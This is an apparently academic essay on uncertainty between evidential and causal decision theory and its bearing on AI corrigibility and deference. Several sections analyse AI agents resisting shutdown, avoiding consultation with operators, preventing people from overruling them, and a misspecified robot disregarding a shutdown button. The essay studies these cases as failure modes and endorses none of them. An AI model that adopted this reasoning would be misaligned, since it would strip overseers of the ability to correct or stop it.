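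MacAskill finds the same pattern in an example that philosophers have long used against EDT. Susan wants to smoke. A lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. EDT advises against smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion, but most people think she should smoke. MacAskill then changes the story so that the lesion makes people burst into flames on their 35th birthday. Susan turns 35 tomorrow, and she hardly cares about the cigarette. In this version, he thinks she shouldn't smoke.

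Another explanation for these reactions is that people may find it hard to believe that the predictor only predicts. Anyone who half suspects that taking one box causes the doses to be there has a causal reason to take one box when a million lives depend on it. MacAskill replies that his judgement stays the same if ten thousand children's lives replace the gum. With those numbers, a faint suspicion could not explain his choice, but a moderate one, above about 1%, still could. MacAskill and colleagues also ran a survey in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake for EDT, but this suspicion would also explain that result.

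MacAskill's Four-box Predictor combines the two High-Stakes cases. The agent faces both pairs of boxes at once and can decide on each pair separately. EDT recommends taking only the two closed boxes, and CDT recommends taking all four. Meta decision theory's recommendation is odder than in either case alone. It recommends taking three boxes, the closed box from the first pair and both boxes from the second.

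Taking three boxes leaves behind only the open box with the stick of gum. According to either theory, this is worse than the best option by one stick of gum, while the option each theory ranks first risks a million lives if the other theory is correct. The agent knowingly picks something that neither theory ranks first. MacAskill thinks Nozick's view misdescribes this choice, because on that view taking three boxes is simply correct, and there is no sense in which the agent ought to have taken two or four.

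None of this settles whether agents ought to hedge, which MacAskill and colleagues call an open question. Their argument based on hedging depends on the answer being yes.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

In Moral Newcomb as described so far, the agent's choice depends on its credences. With 5% credence in EDT it takes both boxes, and with 15% it takes one. MacAskill and colleagues argue that for an altruistic agent in a large universe, the credences hardly matter.

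Their reason is that the agent is probably not alone. Many other people, and perhaps aliens, will reason in much the same way and face similar problems. If this agent takes one box, that is evidence that they do too, and that they save more lives as a result. EDT counts those lives. CDT doesn't, because the agent's choice has no effect on what the others do. Correlated agents therefore raise the stakes for EDT and leave them unchanged for CDT:

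| Perfectly correlated agents, including this one | Lives at stake under EDT | Lives at stake under CDT | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 1 | 10.2% |
| 10 | 88 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 8,800 | 1 | 0.011% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.8 million | 1 | 0.000011% |

The correlation between agents' choices can be weak. For an agent with 1% credence in EDT to favor taking one box, EDT's stakes must grow by a factor of 11.25. If its taking one box makes each of the other agents one percentage point more likely to do the same, 1,025 other agents are enough. MacAskill and colleagues think this number is modest, given an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives.

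An agent in this position is still uncertain. It may be 99% confident in CDT and may say so if asked. But with 1,000 perfectly correlated agents, it takes one box whether its credence in EDT is 99%, 50% or 1%, so an observer who saw only its choices would think it was convinced of EDT.

The wager depends on what the agent cares about. If its utility function covers only the patients in one hospital, lives saved elsewhere add no utility, and the threshold stays at 10.2%. The wager also depends on other agents facing a similar problem, since a correlation with agents who never meet a predictor doesn't raise the stakes.

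MacAskill and colleagues extend the argument beyond EDT to functional decision theory, a relative of UDT that also accounts for agents who reason alike without influencing each other. UDT can outweigh CDT even when no other agents are involved. In counterfactual mugging, UDT values a policy of paying at $4,950 more than refusing, while CDT values refusing at $100 more than paying. An agent unsure between the two theories would pay once its credence in UDT passed about 2%.

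If the universe is infinite, as several leading cosmological theories imply, infinitely many copies of the agent face the same choice. Together they save infinitely many lives whichever option they choose, so adding up the lives saved no longer distinguishes the options. MacAskill and colleagues instead compare the totals within a region around the agent and let the region grow. If similar agents outnumber contrary ones in every large enough region, the stakes under EDT grow without limit while those under CDT stay at one life, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough to favor the option it recommends. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that moving the same people around, without changing their welfare, can change which option is better.

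### Comparing value between theories

These thresholds assume that a life counts for the same amount under both theories. Such an assumption is hard to justify between moral theories. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of a theory that values only happiness and another that values only cultivating virtue. Neither theory includes a way to convert between happiness and virtue, and without one we can't average the values the two theories assign to an option.

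MacAskill and colleagues answer that EDT and CDT don't disagree about what is valuable. Each multiplies the value of every possible outcome, V(O), by a probability and adds up the results. They differ only in which probability they use:

- EDT uses P(O | A), the probability of outcome O given that the agent does A.
- CDT uses P(A ⇒ O), the probability that O would happen if the agent were to do A.

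The same V can go into both sums. *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* (Harris, 2021) takes a similar approach to theories that disagree about risk. These theories can all agree on the value of an act with only one possible outcome, and those values provide a common scale for risky acts.

For an artificial agent with a fixed utility function, V is that function. An agent that is also unsure of its values could average its candidate utility functions, but it would first have to compare them with each other, which brings back the problem about happiness and virtue.

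MacAskill and colleagues answer the worry that a common scale is biased towards EDT with a case in which it favours CDT. Critics have made a similar complaint about comparing total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism. If the two theories agree about a world with one inhabitant, the total view has far more at stake in any populous world and almost always decides the choice. In MacAskill and colleagues' case, an agent can take a sure $10,000 for charity along with a closed box that may hold $20,000. Its evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, always makes the same choice, and gives the proceeds to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The twin's choice offsets half the good, so EDT's stakes fall from $9,600 to $4,800, while CDT's remain at $10,000.

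The reply shows that the scale doesn't favour EDT. Someone who still disliked the result could borrow Ted Lockhart's proposal for moral theories and rescale each theory's values so that the gap between its best and worst options is always the same size. EDT's 8,800 lives and CDT's one life would then count equally. With only two options, the agent would follow whichever theory it thought more likely, and the wager would fail. But the rescaling would also fail to support the judgements about the High-Stakes cases, which were the main reason for hedging.

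### Agents that choose the opposite way

Some agents might tend to take both boxes when this one takes one. If they were as numerous as the agents that choose as it does, the evidence about the two groups would cancel out. MacAskill and colleagues think this unlikely, because an agent should expect similar reasoners to reach similar conclusions unless it has reason to think it is unusual. They add that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If the contrary agents were in the majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, with a great deal at stake, so the agent would still be following EDT.

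The point about coincidence is weaker than it looks, because the stakes under EDT depend on the agent's beliefs about the numbers. If the agent is certain that one group outnumbers the other by a million but thinks either group is equally likely to be the larger, the expected surplus is zero, even though the actual numbers are far from balanced.

That leaves the inductive argument, which would be enough even if it provided only slight support. If the agent thinks it 50.001% likely that the surplus is on its side and 49.999% likely that it isn't, the expected surplus is 20 agents, and about 10 are enough to outweigh 99% credence in CDT. An equally small difference in the other direction would make EDT recommend taking both boxes. It is hard to see what evidence could justify such fine distinctions, so the wager is more convincing about which theory will dominate than about what that theory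 will recommend.

### Doubts about the meta rule

Meta decision theory is only one candidate, and an agent may doubt it too. MacAskill distinguishes a causal version from an evidential one, which differ only when an act is evidence about which decision theory is correct. In his example, Sophie has 51% credence in EDT and regards the behaviour of typical people, including herself, as good evidence about which theory is correct. Taking one box would save two million lives under either theory. Taking both would save one million under EDT and three million under CDT. With her present credences, taking both would save an expected 1.98 million, so the causal version recommends taking one box. But if she took both, her credence in CDT would rise to 60%. The evidential version uses that credence, which raises the expected number saved by taking both to 2.2 million, so it recommends taking both.

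To choose between these versions, Sophie would need a rule about meta rules, then a rule about those rules, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues regard this regress as a major challenge to hedging, but assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution.

MacAskill had earlier offered two replies. The first is that if it is arbitrary to stop at doubts about decision theories, it is just as arbitrary for ordinary decision theory to stop at doubts about facts. The second is that an agent can often stop without being arbitrary, because all the rules it takes seriously agree, as the causal and evidential versions nearly always do. He also describes an agent divided between a risk-neutral and a risk-averse rule, whose ranking of its two options reverses at every level. He accepts that there may be no fact about which option is most rational for that agent.

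Philip Trammell has proved that, under certain conditions, the values converge at higher levels. Suppose an agent is evenly split, at every level, between two rules. One averages the values from the level below, and the other, more cautious rule takes the midpoint between that average and the lowest of those values. If an option is worth 8 under one decision theory and 0 under another, and the agent has credence one half in each, the averaging rule values it at 4 and the cautious rule at 2. One level up, the values are 3 and 2.5, and at the next level they are 2.75 and 2.625. They converge on 2⅔, which the agent can use without deciding which rule is right.

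Harris lists the conditions and finds them too strict for most real believers. One is that every rule must give an option a value strictly between the highest and lowest values from the level below. My Favourite Theory breaks this condition, since with two theories it always picks one of the extremes, yet MacAskill and colleagues say nobody should give it zero credence. The values might still converge, but Trammell's proof no longer guarantees it. A rule that goes only by the worst case is a bigger problem. If the agent gives it 1% credence at every level and averages otherwise, the option's value falls from 4 to 3.96, then to 3.92, and so on towards 0.

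Harris also thinks it unreasonable to require such calculations of someone who sees a child drowning, and instead proposes the principle "when forced, do your best". The agent can always deliberate further, so at each point it uses its current judgement to compare thinking longer with acting now. It stops when more thought no longer seems worthwhile. Harris applies this even to an agent that could compute almost anything using little energy, because deliberating for ever would use up the resources it needed to achieve anything else. An agent that doubted this principle would face a further regress, which Harris leaves unsolved.

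Designers can't leave the matter open in the same way, because they have to build something. In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) finds that they face a similar regress and that existing strategies for stopping it are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. If designers choose meta decision theory with a common scale, the agent can doubt EDT and CDT but not the rule that weighs them. If that rule gives EDT too much influence, no amount of evidence about the two theories would lead the agent to correct it. Soares and colleagues described the same weakness in an agent whose only uncertainty was whether opiates or stimulants would satisfy people better.

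## The same argument applied to decision theories

Designers who build in a rule for weighing EDT against CDT have to get that rule right themselves. They could instead have the agent depend on what people would conclude about decision theory, much as an agent unsure of its values depends on what people want.

### Leaving the question to people

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposes this in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. Nobody can write down a utility function U that captures a person's preferences, so he defines U(w) indirectly, as how good the person would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI would then choose the action a with the highest expected U, given that it does a. That instruction is incomplete, because someone still has to assign probabilities to the possible worlds and decide what "given that it does a" means, which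 is where EDT and CDT differ.

Christiano's solution is to have people judge actions instead of worlds. He defines U′(a) as how good the person would judge action a to be after idealised reflection, and has the AI maximise expected U′. The imagined reflection includes whatever work people would have done to settle decision theory. Until the AI knows how that reflection would turn out, it averages over its guesses.

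In Moral Newcomb, an agent takes either a closed box that may hold ten doses of a cure or that box plus one certain dose. An AI that defers in this way would ask which choice people would approve of if they thought about it for long enough. If it sees a 30% chance that they would settle on EDT, it gives EDT's expected values a weight of 30%. It needs no opinion about whether EDT is correct, because its uncertainty is about which theory people would settle on, which is a matter of fact.

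Christiano admits that this feels like a cheat. The AI must still estimate how good its actions are, and redefining the target doesn't make that easier. But it spares the designers from committing to a definition that might be wrong. Arbital adds that U′ may be easier to define than U. Possible worlds are huge, and people might have to change a lot before they could judge one, while actions are "close to home".

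Christiano argues that the people reflecting need to understand the consequences of each action only as well as the AI does, because a consequence that the AI can't anticipate can't affect its forecast of their judgement. He takes more seriously the problem that a very capable AI probably won't work by scoring every possible action. It will also have to decide what to think about, and the aim of maximising expected U might help organise such a system in a way that maximising expected U′ would not. Christiano considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, but he isn't convinced that people can't delegate the subject to an AI.

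A more cautious design would extend corrigibility to decision theory. The agent, which we can call decision-theoretically corrigible, would avoid actions that rely on a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and would help them work out which theory they do endorse. In the blackmail case about a possible scandal, only EDT supports paying the researcher $100 million, so this agent wouldn't pay while people might still reject EDT. In Moral Newcomb, both options rely on a disputed theory, so it would have to ask people. As it learned to predict what people would endorse, it would have to avoid fewer actions.

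### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky's argument is about values, and Christiano's article doesn't discuss what the AI will do once it can predict the result of the reflection. Combining the two gives the following argument, which is a reconstruction that neither of them states:

1. The agent should choose by whichever decision theory people would endorse after reflection, and it is unsure which theory that is.
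2. What people say and do now is evidence about what they would endorse.
3. While the agent is unsure, it expects to do better by consulting people than by acting on its own guess.
4. It can get the same evidence in other ways, for instance by reading what people have written about decision theory and modelling how they reason.
5. Once it can predict their answer, consulting them adds nothing.
6. It can foresee this, so it already has a reason to prevent people from overruling it before it has finished learning.

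Step 1 is Christiano's design, and steps 4 to 6 apply Yudkowsky's reasoning about values to decision theories. The design makes step 4 easier to believe, because an AI that follows indirect decision theory only has to predict what people would conclude. It could draw on more than fifty years of published argument about Newcomb's problem, and on its knowledge of which arguments tend to change people's minds. An AI that had to find the correct decision theory might never manage it, and it isn't obvious what would count as evidence.

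Step 2 is weaker than it looks, because the people who supervise the AI are not the idealised people whose judgement it is trying to follow. According to Christiano, the reflection has to be as wise as the AI, and the AI's operators may be much less wise. If an operator tells the AI to take both boxes, but the AI predicts that she would change her mind after a few centuries of thought, it is designed to act on its prediction. Yudkowsky's agent was in a similar position when its programmers tried to shut it down even though letting it continue scored higher on the correct function.

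### What an answer is worth

Step 3 can be checked with the figures for Moral Newcomb. Let c be the agent's credence in EDT, whether that means its credence that EDT is correct or its credence that people would endorse it. There are 8.8 lives at stake under EDT and one life under CDT. If the agent takes one box, its expected loss is 1 − c, because it loses one life if the answer is CDT. If it takes both, its expected loss is 8.8c. Left to itself it picks the option with the smaller expected loss. Advisers who always knew the answer would save it from that loss, so their advice is worth

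min{8.8c, 1 − c} lives.

The incentive to consult has the same form as the incentive to defer in the off-switch game, except that U is now the advantage of taking one box over taking both, rather than the value of the robot's proposed action. U is +8.8 with probability c and −1 with probability 1 − c, so the expected gains are 8.8c and the expected losses are 1 − c. The incentive to consult is the smaller of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result for a rational person therefore carries over. Unless the agent is certain of one theory, it strictly prefers to consult advisers who never err.

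Their advice is most valuable at c = 10.2%, where the agent switches from two boxes to one and the advice is worth about 0.9 lives. Its value falls to 0.5 lives at c = 50% and 0.01 at c = 99%, and approaches zero at both ends of the scale.

Now suppose the advisers name the wrong theory 5% of the time. Compared with always taking both boxes, obeying them gains 0.95 × 8.8c − 0.05 × (1 − c), or 8.41c − 0.05. Taking one box without asking gains 9.8c − 1. Obeying is therefore the best of the three policies only when c is between about 0.006 and 0.68. The last three columns of the table give the expected number of lives gained, compared with acting alone:

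| Credence in EDT | Choice without advice | Obey advisers who never err | Obey advisers who err 5% of the time | Hear those fallible advisers, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Both boxes | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 1% | Both boxes | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10% | Both boxes | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 50% | One box | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 90% | One box | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 99% | One box | 0.01 | −0.43 | 0 |

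The range is lopsided because the two kinds of bad advice do different amounts of harm. Wrongly telling the agent to take both boxes loses 8.8 lives, while wrongly telling it to take only one box loses one life. An agent that is 99% confident in CDT will therefore still obey its advisers, but an agent that is 70% confident in EDT won't.

The last column never falls below zero because an agent that hears the advice and then decides for itself can always ignore the advice. Neth makes the same point with an AI assistant that is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The assistant is 90% sure that she would like it, and expects a booking to be worth 40 units of utility to her. If there is a 2% chance that her answer will mislead the assistant, leaving the decision to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and keeping the decision is worth exactly 40, because the assistant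 will book the hotel whatever she replies. Similarly, an agent with 90% credence in EDT will listen to its advisers and then take one box. Good's theorem about free evidence therefore supports asking for advice but not deferring to it.

Step 4 weakens the case for obeying the advisers. At c = 50%, obeying them gains about 4.16 lives compared with always taking both boxes. If the agent could study the question by itself and get the right answer 99% of the time, it would gain 4.35 lives, so it would rather study than obey as long as the study led to the loss of fewer than about 0.2 lives. If its operators then decided to stop the study and install CDT permanently, the agent would take both boxes in every such problem. Its motive in step 6 is therefore that it would value being left alone at 4.35 lives for this problem and would expect more problems to come.

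The agent can also stop obeying without learning anything about decision theories. Suppose it discovers that it is one of 1,000 perfectly correlated agents facing the same problem. As in the Evidentialist's Wager, the stakes under EDT then rise to 8,800 lives, while the stakes under CDT remain at one. If the agent's credence in EDT is c, learning which theory is right is now worth min{8,800c, 1 − c}, which is never more than one life. At c = 50%, obeying advisers who err 5% of the time would, in expectation, save about half a life through cases where CDT is right and they correct the agent, but lose 220 lives through cases where EDT is right and they mislead it. The agent stops obeying these advisers once its credence in EDT passes about 0.2%.

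Yudkowsky's agent stopped deferring because it had learned which utility function was correct, but an agent uncertain about decision theories can give EDT and CDT equal credence and still have almost no use for advice. Something similar can happen in the off-switch game, where a robot's incentive to defer shrinks as the expected value of its action moves away from zero. In the decision-theory case, though, the incentive shrinks because of how many other agents exist, which an AI might learn long before anyone settles the debate over Newcomb's problem.

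### The five-dollar book

All of these calculations assume that the agent values knowing which decision theory is right. MacAskill and colleagues show that this assumption needs explaining, using the example of a $5 book from the distant future that settles which theory is correct. The reader will forget the book's contents immediately after choosing in Moral Newcomb, so the only possible benefit is a better choice in that problem.

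If EDT is correct, buying the book and then taking one box is worse than taking one box without buying it, because the book costs $5. If CDT is correct, buying the book and then taking both boxes is worse than taking both without buying it, for the same reason. So whichever theory is correct recommends against buying the book. Because refusing to buy it still seems reckless, MacAskill and colleagues conclude that there must be a sense of "ought" that depends on the agent's uncertainty about decision theories, and not only on which theory is correct.

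The parallel with values begins to fail here. The doctor could use expected utility, the rule she already followed, to work out the value of a laboratory test. An agent unsure only of its values can likewise use its decision theory to work out the value of learning about them. But an agent unsure whether EDT or CDT is right can't use either to justify finding out. It needs a further rule that gives weight to both, such as meta decision theory.

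My Favourite Theory wouldn't help, because both decision theories recommend against buying the book. Meta decision theory recommends buying it in almost every case. If a life is worth $5 million, then $5 is worth a millionth of a life, and the agent should buy the book unless its confidence in EDT is above 99.9999% or below about one in nine million.

Even this depends on how the designers write the rule. Suppose the agent has 50% credence in EDT and treats "read the book and obey it" as a single option. It expects to take one box half the time and both boxes half the time, so it values obeying the book no more than tossing a coin. Under EDT, that option is worth 5.5 lives, halfway between 9.9 for one box and 1.1 for both. Under CDT, it is worth 10x + 0.5, where x is the agent's credence that the closed box is full. The average of these values is 5x + 3, while the average for taking one box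 straight away is 5x + 4.95, so this agent would refuse the book even if it were free.

The mistake is to ignore the link between the book's answer and the correct theory. EDT's figures should count only if EDT is correct, and in that case the agent will learn from the book that it should take one box, for 9.9 lives. If CDT is correct, the agent will learn that it should take both, for 10x + 1. The average is now 5x + 5.45. This is half a life better than taking one box straight away, which matches the formula. MacAskill and colleagues make the same link when they suppose that a reader will take one box if EDT is correct. Designers would have to build this link into the agent, because neither EDT nor CDT supplies it.

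Suppose an agent follows EDT without a further rule and thinks there is a 20% chance that the book would convert it to CDT. Once converted, it would take both boxes, which would lose 8.8 lives by its present standard. So it should be willing to give up as much as 1.76 lives to avoid reading the book, rather than merely decline it. It has the same reason to resist as the agent whose programmers wanted to replace U with U*.

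Indirect decision theory also has a further rule, though a less obvious one. The AI averages over its guesses about what people would think once they had finished reflecting, and Christiano chose this averaging. Those people would already know the right choice and would see no point in the AI spending $5 on a book to find out, so the AI buys the book only because it averages. If people would reject averaging on reflection, the AI could discover this, but it would still use averaging to decide how to respond.

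### Agents that would rather not know

An agent with a suitable further rule wants to know which decision theory is right, but it may still refuse other information. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent following EDT turns down a free look inside the box. In Moral Newcomb, an agent with 50% credence in EDT would pay for the book but refuse a free look, because it would expect looking to make it take both boxes and lose 3.9 lives.

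An agent could want to avoid consulting people for the same reason. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box and ask no one for advice. Asking is then evidence that the box is empty, so the same agent again expects to lose 3.9 lives by asking. This predictor is artificial, but an agent that bargains with others who can model it might well do worse if they expect it to check with its operators first.

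An agent that is unsure how to treat risk can also prefer to avoid information. Harris has worked out when information about decision theories is worth having, but only for theories that differ about risk, leaving aside the dispute between EDT and CDT. Harris starts from the known result that only an agent that maximises expected utility will always accept free information about ordinary facts. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer not to look, because the evidence could mislead it into choosing a worse option than it would have picked otherwise.

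Learning about decision theories raises another problem. Harris imagines a theory called Worse, which ranks an agent's options as the agent does but gives each a lower value. An agent that learns that Worse is correct will do what it would have done anyway, but will value that choice less. Harris proves that an agent will never prefer to avoid information if, whatever it might learn, its best option will look at least as good afterwards as it does now. Without that guarantee, some ways of valuing the options lead an agent to refuse information. The proof assumes only that no theory values an option above its best possible outcome or below its worst.

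Moral Newcomb doesn't meet Harris's condition. Suppose the agent's credence in EDT is 50%, and it also thinks the closed box is 50% likely to be full. Without asking, its best option is to take one box, which is worth 7.45 lives on average. If it asks, its best option is worth 9.9 if it learns that EDT is correct and 6 if it learns that CDT is correct. Under meta decision theory, asking is worth the average of these, 7.95, so the agent asks. An agent that averaged when choosing between boxes, but judged asking by the worst possible answer, would value asking at 6 and so wouldn't ask.

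Oddly, that agent is cautious about answers but not about boxes. If it judged everything by the worst case, it would value taking one box at 5, taking both at 1.1 and asking at 6, so it would ask. Harris's result shows that a designer can't assume cautious agents will want to learn about decision theories, but it doesn't show that they will usually avoid doing so.

Neth gives two reasons why designers might end up with agents that don't always value learning. The first is that designers may want such agents. Many people pay special attention to worst cases, and their assistants may need to do the same. Designers may also want an AI that can work with a range of probabilities when the evidence is too thin to support a single number. Agents that dislike this kind of ambiguity also sometimes turn down free information.

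Neth's other reason applies even to agents that maximise expected utility. Good's proof assumes that an agent is certain it will update correctly on what it learns. Neth's *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (2023) gives the example of a teacher who prefers to grade papers without knowing the students' names. The names might be useful evidence, since a student who got an A on the last paper is more likely to deserve a high mark on this one. But the teacher knows she might give that evidence too much weight, so she may grade better without the names.

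An AI could also worry that it will update wrongly itself. Neth says that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, so real systems will at best approximate it. Neth adds that any physical system can go wrong, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will realise this. If the agent gives any nonzero probability to updating wrongly, there will be some situation in which it should refuse free information.

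The table's agent with 90% credence in EDT shows how this could happen with advice about decision theories. It consults advisers who are wrong 5% of the time. If they tell it CDT is correct, its credence in EDT should fall to about 32%. That is still high enough for it to take one box, so the advice should make no difference. But suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance it would overreact to that answer and take both boxes. Hearing the advice would then mean an expected loss of 0.03 lives, so the agent would rather not hear it.

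Philosophical arguments seem especially likely to raise this worry. An agent can check a thermometer reading against a second thermometer, but it has no comparable way to check whether an argument for CDT should convince it. If it stops listening for that reason, it may never become fully updated. But its uncertainty won't lead it to consult its operators either, so they will have no more influence over its choices than if it had been certain from the start.

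## Whether the agent would become confident of the right answer

An agent that stops consulting its operators may have learned everything they could have told it, in which case it no longer needs correcting. Defenders of built-in uncertainty about values make this their main argument in reply to Yudkowsky.

In the earlier example, his agent expected to score 90 by avoiding shutdown and 70 by handing over to people. Suppose one of its three candidate functions does capture what people want, and the agent is right about both scores. Then, by the programmers' own standard, the outcome would be 20 points better if the agent resisted shutdown.

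The defenders add that an agent that is wrong about the scores has made an ordinary mistake, and that better reasoners make fewer of those. They accept that designers may leave the true function off the list of candidates, and that developers may prefer systems that get things done to systems with accurate beliefs. Both problems are serious, but neither arises because the agent stops deferring.

Critics can accept most of this and still object that the uncertainty doesn't serve its purpose. Corrigibility appealed to designers because people could fix an agent's values if the designers had specified them badly. An agent that defers only because it is uncertain lets people do this only while it is still learning. After that, the outcome depends on which values it has learned, so designers still have to solve the problem they had hoped to avoid, which is finding a procedure that would reach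 the right values given unlimited data.

The two sides disagree mainly about how hard that procedure is to write and how soon it will matter. Someone who expects agents to stay far from fully updated for a long time, or research on human psychology to keep pace with AI, can still think the protection is worth having.

### Confident mistakes about values

An agent can fail to learn the truth if it has a misspecified prior, meaning that its starting beliefs leave out the truth or link the evidence to it wrongly. Carey built a small game to show how this defeats deference. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ describes her values. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. She knows θ, but the robot knows only that it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

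The programmers gave the robot this formula correctly in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, they made a sign error, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It doesn't account for the possibility that its formula is wrong. Since 2 and 54 are both greater than 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No game can be worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative however well the person plays.

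Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The faulty formula implies that a sensible person would never press it, so if she does, the robot treats her order as one of the rare mistakes it expects her to make. Even proof that θ is 1 would make the robot's error worse, raising its estimate of the risky action's value from 28 (the average of 2 and 54) to 54, when the true value is −50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's values are correct, so the theorem doesn't apply to this robot. Carey points out that if the formula or the prior is wrong, those beliefs will not converge on the truth. To be safe, an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer can reason over every possible world and every possible set of values. Designers will have to use shortcuts, and any of them could introduce an error that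 makes the agent unsafe.

In a comment under *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an adviser to the project gives a more familiar example. An AI is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, so when you ask for chocolate, it concludes that you are too embarrassed to admit to liking such a plain flavor.

Suppose the AI follows Bayes' rule correctly and starts out 95% sure that you want vanilla. If it thinks vanilla lovers ask for chocolate just as often as chocolate lovers do, your request gives it no evidence and it stays at 95%. If it thinks vanilla lovers protest 90% of the time and chocolate lovers only 60%, each protest makes it more certain, and after five it is 99.3% sure.

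Another participant in that discussion argues that human irrationality isn't the underlying problem, because an agent could still learn from irrational people if it knew exactly how they make mistakes. Someone replies that nobody can remove all the errors from a model of those mistakes without simulating a human mind.

Designers could at least have the agent reserve some probability for the possibility that all its candidates are wrong. If it reserved one chance in a billion, it would need about 30 bits of evidence to reach even odds, meaning observations a billion times likelier if all the candidates are wrong than if one is right. But the agent also has to judge how likely each observation would be if they are all wrong. If it expects frightened programmers to reach for the button just as often when a candidate is right, seeing them do so won't count as evidence.

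Even if the agent's prior includes the truth, the agent may not become confident of it. A person who wants chocolate and chooses well behaves exactly like a person who wants vanilla and always picks the opposite of what she wants. No record of her choices can distinguish these explanations, so the agent will favour whichever its designers made more probable at the start.

### Scoring decision theories by results

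Uncertainty about decision theories has this last difficulty from the start. The doctor's laboratory test was useful because each infection made a different result likely. EDT and CDT don't make different predictions about Newcomb's problem, so an agent that gives EDT a credence of 30% should still give it 30% after watching a million games.

For its credence to move, the designers must tell the agent what to treat as evidence. The obvious candidate is how well each theory has paid in the past. Suppose 1,000 agents play Newcomb's problem, half taking one box and half taking both, against a predictor that is right about 99% of each group:

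| | Agents who took one box | Agents who took both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 495 agents, $1,000,000 each | 5 agents, $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 5 agents, $0 each | 495 agents, $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The bottom row shows that agents who took one box did better overall, by $979,000. But we can also compare agents who faced the same boxes, as a medical researcher might compare patients who were equally ill before treatment. Among agents with a full box, those who took both did better by $1,000, and the same is true among agents with an empty box.

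Both calculations are correct. The overall average shows how well agents do given that they take one box, which is the quantity EDT uses. The comparison within groups holds the contents of the box fixed, as CDT does. Given the same 1,000 games, an agent will become confident of EDT if it scores the theories by overall averages, and of CDT if it scores them within groups.

An experiment wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose the agents choose by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee, and the opaque box is full half the time. Taking one box then averages $500,000 and taking both averages $501,000. This result doesn't favour CDT over EDT, because randomising has removed the link between choice and prediction. Without that link, a defender of EDT would also take both boxes.

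The result also depends on which problems the record includes. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that EDT's higher average return in Newcomb problems shows little, because for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better than the other. He describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

The earlier blackmail example illustrates the same point with figures. An agent that follows EDT loses an average of $99.6 million by paying, so if we add up winnings, EDT does better than CDT only if the agent has faced at least 102 Newcomb problems for every such blackmail. An agent that had faced fewer would conclude that CDT was better, without having learned anything about rationality in general.

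UDT raises a further question about when to start counting an agent's winnings. In counterfactual mugging, refusing to pay does better if we count from after the coin lands heads, but paying does better on average if we count from before the toss. Insisting on either starting point therefore assumes an answer to whether the agent should pay.

*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) concludes from problems of this kind that "winning" gives very little guidance about which beliefs and decision rules to adopt. It argues that the standard either is so loose that a very wide range of decisions meets it, or measures success in a way that has no connection with the agent's real goals unless we make further assumptions.

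One reply is that an agent could try several strategies and keep whichever does best. This works for an agent that sees its results and can always try again. But an agent that cares about the distant future never observes most of what it cares about, and some mistakes are permanent. A strategy's past success is also a guide to the future only if whatever caused it will continue to operate, and the record alone can't show that it will.

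### Intuitions, proofs and human judgement

Philosophers rely heavily on intuitions about cases, and an agent could treat these as evidence, but they conflict. Most people think Susan should smoke if a lesion causes both her smoking and her cancer, which favours CDT. MacAskill thinks an agent should give up a stick of gum when a million lives depend on a prediction, which favours EDT. The agent would have to decide how much weight to give each intuition.

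*When do intuitions need to be reliable?* points out that when someone uses a gut feeling to predict something, it makes sense to ask how often such feelings are right. Someone who distrusts a stranger on sight, for example, can check later how the stranger behaved. An intuition about Newcomb's problem can't be checked this way, because no later event shows whether taking one box was rational.

The same piece notes that an intuition can also predict what a person would believe after several years of thought. This is useful for indirect decision theory, in which the AI tries to forecast what people would conclude on reflection. The AI could ask people about Newcomb's problem, ask them again after a year of study and see which of their first reactions they still held. But Christiano's definition depends on an idealised reflection that nobody has completed. To extend the results from one year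 to centuries, the AI would need assumptions about which changes of mind were progress and which were drift or manipulation.

Formal arguments look more promising, since an AI can check a proof with almost no risk of error. But a proof only transfers confidence from its premises to its conclusion. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes Newcomb's problem as a conflict between expected-utility maximisation and dominance, the principle of preferring an act that does better whatever the box contains. Each side can prove its recommendation from its own principle, so an AI could verify both proofs and still not know which principle to give up.

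Some people try to avoid this by showing that certain agents are sure to lose money through their own choices. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept that a sure loss is bad, but point out that many beliefs and decision rules avoid one. Such arguments can therefore rule out some theories without showing which of the rest is right.

The paper on infra-Bayesian agents also holds that neither EDT nor CDT accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. If so, an agent that divides its credence between those two theories has a misspecified prior, and studying more arguments can only make it more confident of one wrong theory or the other. Adding UDT would help only if UDT, or something the agent would recognise as a version of it, were correct.

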